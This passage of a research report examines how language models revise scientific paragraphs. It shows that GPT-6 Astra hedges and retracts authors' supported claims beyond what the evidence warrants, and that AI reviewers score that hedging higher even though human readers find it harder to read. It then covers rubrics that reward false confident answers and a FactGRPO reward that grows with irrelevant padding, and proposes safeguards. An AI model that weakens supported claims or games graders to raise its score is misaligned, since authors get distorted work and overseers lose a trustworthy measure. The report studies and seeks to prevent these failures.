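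The qualification counts seem fairly reliable. When the researchers planted sentences of known types, the coder flagged 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and only 6% of the ordinary claims and genuine limitations.

"Ungrounded" means only that the qualification is missing from the material the model received. Each model received one paragraph, so it couldn't check whether the rest of the paper supported a claim. In a second task, the models wrote new paragraphs from sheets listing the method and all the results of 16 of the papers. The differences between models were smaller, but GPT-6 Astra still put at least one ungrounded qualification in every discussion paragraph.

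### Which requests trigger the caution

GPT-6 Astra's caution depended heavily on the request:

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximize the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.2% |
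| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% |

When asked only to polish, all 12 models produced between 0.02 and 0.06 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, close to the authors' own rate of 0.04. The models can therefore improve the language without changing the claims, and they add the caution when invited to check those claims.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that models drew broader conclusions in summaries when instructed to be accurate, but here models made weaker claims when given an accuracy instruction. The models and tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but developers can't assume that such an instruction will move claims in a particular direction.

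The researchers also had four models critique their own output and revise it in response. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 11% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18% and GPT-6 Astra 25%, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one case, the revision replaced a claim that a network had "better stability properties" with a sentence saying the authors made no such claim. After three rounds, paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

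None of this shows that a penalty on overclaiming caused the behavior. The researchers could observe only the models' output, not their training.

### Was the caution warranted?

Retracting a false claim is an improvement, so two PhD students checked 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers, including 46 that the coder had marked as retracted. GPT-6 Astra made these revisions when asked to address a reviewer's concerns, whereas the 7.9% and 38% came from a different request. The table covers the changed claims for which the students agreed about the paper's support.

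| The claim, according to the full paper | Claims changed | Both students: change warranted | Both students: change unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated or contradicted | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| An explanation that the results neither confirm nor refute | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Supported as written | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both students classed 18 of the changes as retractions. Eight of these concerned overstated or contradicted claims, eight concerned untested explanations, and none concerned a claim that both students considered supported. The students agreed that 13 of the 18 were warranted and one was unnecessary. Most of the retractions were therefore justified, but saying that most corrected overstated results would be a slight overclaim, since just as many concerned explanations.

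One unnecessary change was to a claim that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify research more than other summaries do. The paper's readability scores confirmed the claim, but GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

The check also suggests that the coder counts too many retractions. It marked 46 of the 58 claims as retracted, but at least one student agreed on only 28 of those, and both agreed on 18. If the same error affected the main experiment, the 7.9% would fall to between 3% and 5%. This is a rough estimate from a different set of revisions, but even 3% would be far above the 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

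Added qualifications did worse than retractions. The students checked 60 of them, 36 from GPT-6 Astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. They called a qualification redundant if a careful reader would learn nothing new from it, often because the claim was already limited.

### AI reviewers and human readers disagree

The researchers then compared two versions of the same paragraphs, one that a model had only polished and one it had revised to address a reviewer's concerns. Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the paragraphs from 1 to 10. Four PhD students in computer science read 20 of GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs, and each student saw only one version of any paragraph.

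| Rating of GPT-6 Astra's text | Polished | Revised for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, Claude Sonnet 5 (out of 10) | 5.35 | 6.96 |
| Clarity, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (out of 10) | 7.64 | 8.47 |
| Ease of reading, people (out of 7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed, people (out of 7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem, people (out of 5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The AI reviewers rated the cautious versions as clearer, but people found them harder to read. The AI reviewers also gave the cautious versions higher overall scores for all four writing models tested, by 1.22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5.5.

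The two versions differed in more than their hedges, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 revisions. The AI reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 points. Lost content may explain part of the drop, because scores fell further when Grok removed more words. But even among the paragraphs that lost the fewest words, scores fell by 0.41 points.

The reviewers' preference is partly reasonable. They saw one paragraph and had to judge whether its claims matched its evidence, so a narrower claim could easily seem sounder. They criticized GPT-6 Astra's revisions for excessive hedging more often than its polished versions, but they still gave higher overall scores in the reviews that made this criticism.

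The human result comes from only four people and may not apply to other readers. All four answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. The extra caution therefore did no measurable harm to understanding, but the questions were too easy to detect small differences.

### Rubrics that reward a false answer

A model trained on these AI reviews could reward hack, which means raising its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It could do this by adding redundant qualifications or, with a different rubric, by sounding certain.

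*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics that language models write for other models to apply. Each of its 169 tasks asks for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients.

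Claude Sonnet wrote a 100-point rubric for this question. It gave 15 points for stating a single percentage, 15 for avoiding any hedge, and 20 for answering 0.0% on the grounds that no prevention trials existed. An honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36. An answer that stated 0.0% scored 100, although a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect.

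To measure how common this is, Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write answers designed to score well on each rubric. A rubric counts as exploited if two conditions hold:

1. The answer scores at least as high as a prepared honest answer.
2. The answer breaks a written list of what the evidence does and doesn't allow.

Across 150 tasks, 8% to 26% of the rubrics were exploited in this way, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. The range rose to 36% to 98% on 45 difficult tasks, which the researchers had chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them. Rubrics based directly on the written lists were never exploited on the same 45 tasks. That result is encouraging, but it partly follows from the test's design, since the same lists were used to determine which answers were dishonest.

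The exploitation rates also depend heavily on the final check. For one model's rubrics, three versions of the checker gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%, even though the rubrics, answers and scores were the same each time. The ivermectin example is convincing without these rates, because readers can see which criterion rewards the false answer.

### A reward that grows with irrelevant claims

Padding is another way to raise a score. FactGRPO, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, rewards a model for supported claims. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, the main part of the reward is:

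*S* ÷ (1 + *T*)

Suppose a short answer contains one supported claim about drug X and one overclaim. Its reward is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. If the model adds eight true statements, such as "hypertension is common", the reward rises to 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, although the overclaim remains. Even if the supported share stays at 80%, the reward rises from 0.67 with five claims to 0.76 with twenty.

A supported claim passes the factuality check even if it has nothing to do with the question. Amatya and colleagues found irrelevant supported claims in 36% of the biographies written by their FactGRPO model. When they removed irrelevant claims from the count, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

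The formula creates an incentive to pad, but the reproduction did not show padding increase during training. In a run with a tenth of the published training, the number of supported claims in biographies fell from 12.1 to 10.9. A longer run might give a different result.

### Scoring underclaiming as well

The simplest protection against needless hedging is to count underclaims separately:

underclaiming rate = supported claims that the text weakens or retracts ÷ all supported claims that the text mentions

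Suppose a paper makes ten claims, of which six are supported and four are overstated. One model softens only the four overstated claims, and another softens all ten. Both models then have an overclaiming rate of zero, but their underclaiming rates on the six supported claims are 0% and 100%. An average signed gap wouldn't be a good substitute for the two separate rates, because overclaims and underclaims can cancel out.

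The 38% softening rate for GPT-6 Astra combines supported and overstated claims, so it isn't an underclaiming rate. This matters because the students who checked the changes approved every change to an overstated claim and rejected every change to a supported one.

That separation may be hard to automate. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, a model grader sorted the authors' claims using the careful "strength and scope" instructions described early in this report. Two other PhD students checked 40 of its labels. They both agreed with 9 of the 12 "supported" labels but with none of the 12 "overstated" or "contradicted" ones. The researchers rightly drew no conclusions from the grader's results.

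A confident "no" can also be an overclaim. An early version of the rules in *ImpossibleRubrics* accepted the answer that vitamin D does not reduce mortality, although the evidence was insufficient to decide. Qin and colleagues changed the rules to penalize an unsupported "no" as well as an unsupported "yes", and a repeat test caught the error. Underclaiming still needs its own score, because a model could avoid both errors by never answering.

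### Checking what the text leaves out

An underclaiming score can't detect findings that the text omits. To measure omissions, an evaluator can list the source's main points in advance and count how many the summary conveys. For the first drug X trial, the list might include the direction of the effect, its uncertainty, the patients and the treatment period.

| Summary | Overclaims? | Underclaims? | Main points conveyed |
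|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X lowers blood pressure in patients with hypertension. | Yes | No | 1 of 4 |
| Over 12 weeks, drug X may lower systolic pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Drug X might have some effect on blood pressure in some patients. | No | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| Researchers tested drug X for 12 weeks in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. | No | No | 2 of 4 |

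Only the faithful sentence does well on all three measures. A fixed list also makes padding pointless, because a claim like "hypertension is common" isn't on it. Counting all supported claims would be easier but would have the same problem as FactGRPO's reward.

Tests of arguments should include questions that do have an answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* contains 48 of these, and 36 of them resemble the impossible tasks. Each comes with a correct answer, a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer. A rubric that scores the refusal as highly as the correct answer rewards too much caution.

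### Keeping a human measure out of training

Adding scores gives a model more targets, and it may find a way to satisfy all of them without helping readers. Developers should therefore keep at least one human measure that they never use to train a model or choose between versions. If the automated scores improve while the human measure stays flat or gets worse, they should suspect reward hacking. The AI reviewers and the four students gave opposite ratings, which is an example of this warning sign.

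The human measure should test what readers take away. After reading a summary of the drug X trial, they could say which patients the result covers and how likely the drug is to work. Experts could answer the same questions after reading the full trial. Readers who are more certain than the experts have probably seen an overclaim, and those who are less certain have probably seen an underclaim. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* found that readers thought the writers sounded less certain after GPT-6 Astra's revisions, but without expert answers for comparison, we can't tell whether this was an improvement.

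The evidence for all three safeguards is indirect. The studies show that each one can reveal a failure that an overclaiming score misses, but no study trained a model with all three. Warnings in the instructions may not be enough, since Qin and colleagues found that telling models to write safer rubrics did not eliminate the exploits.
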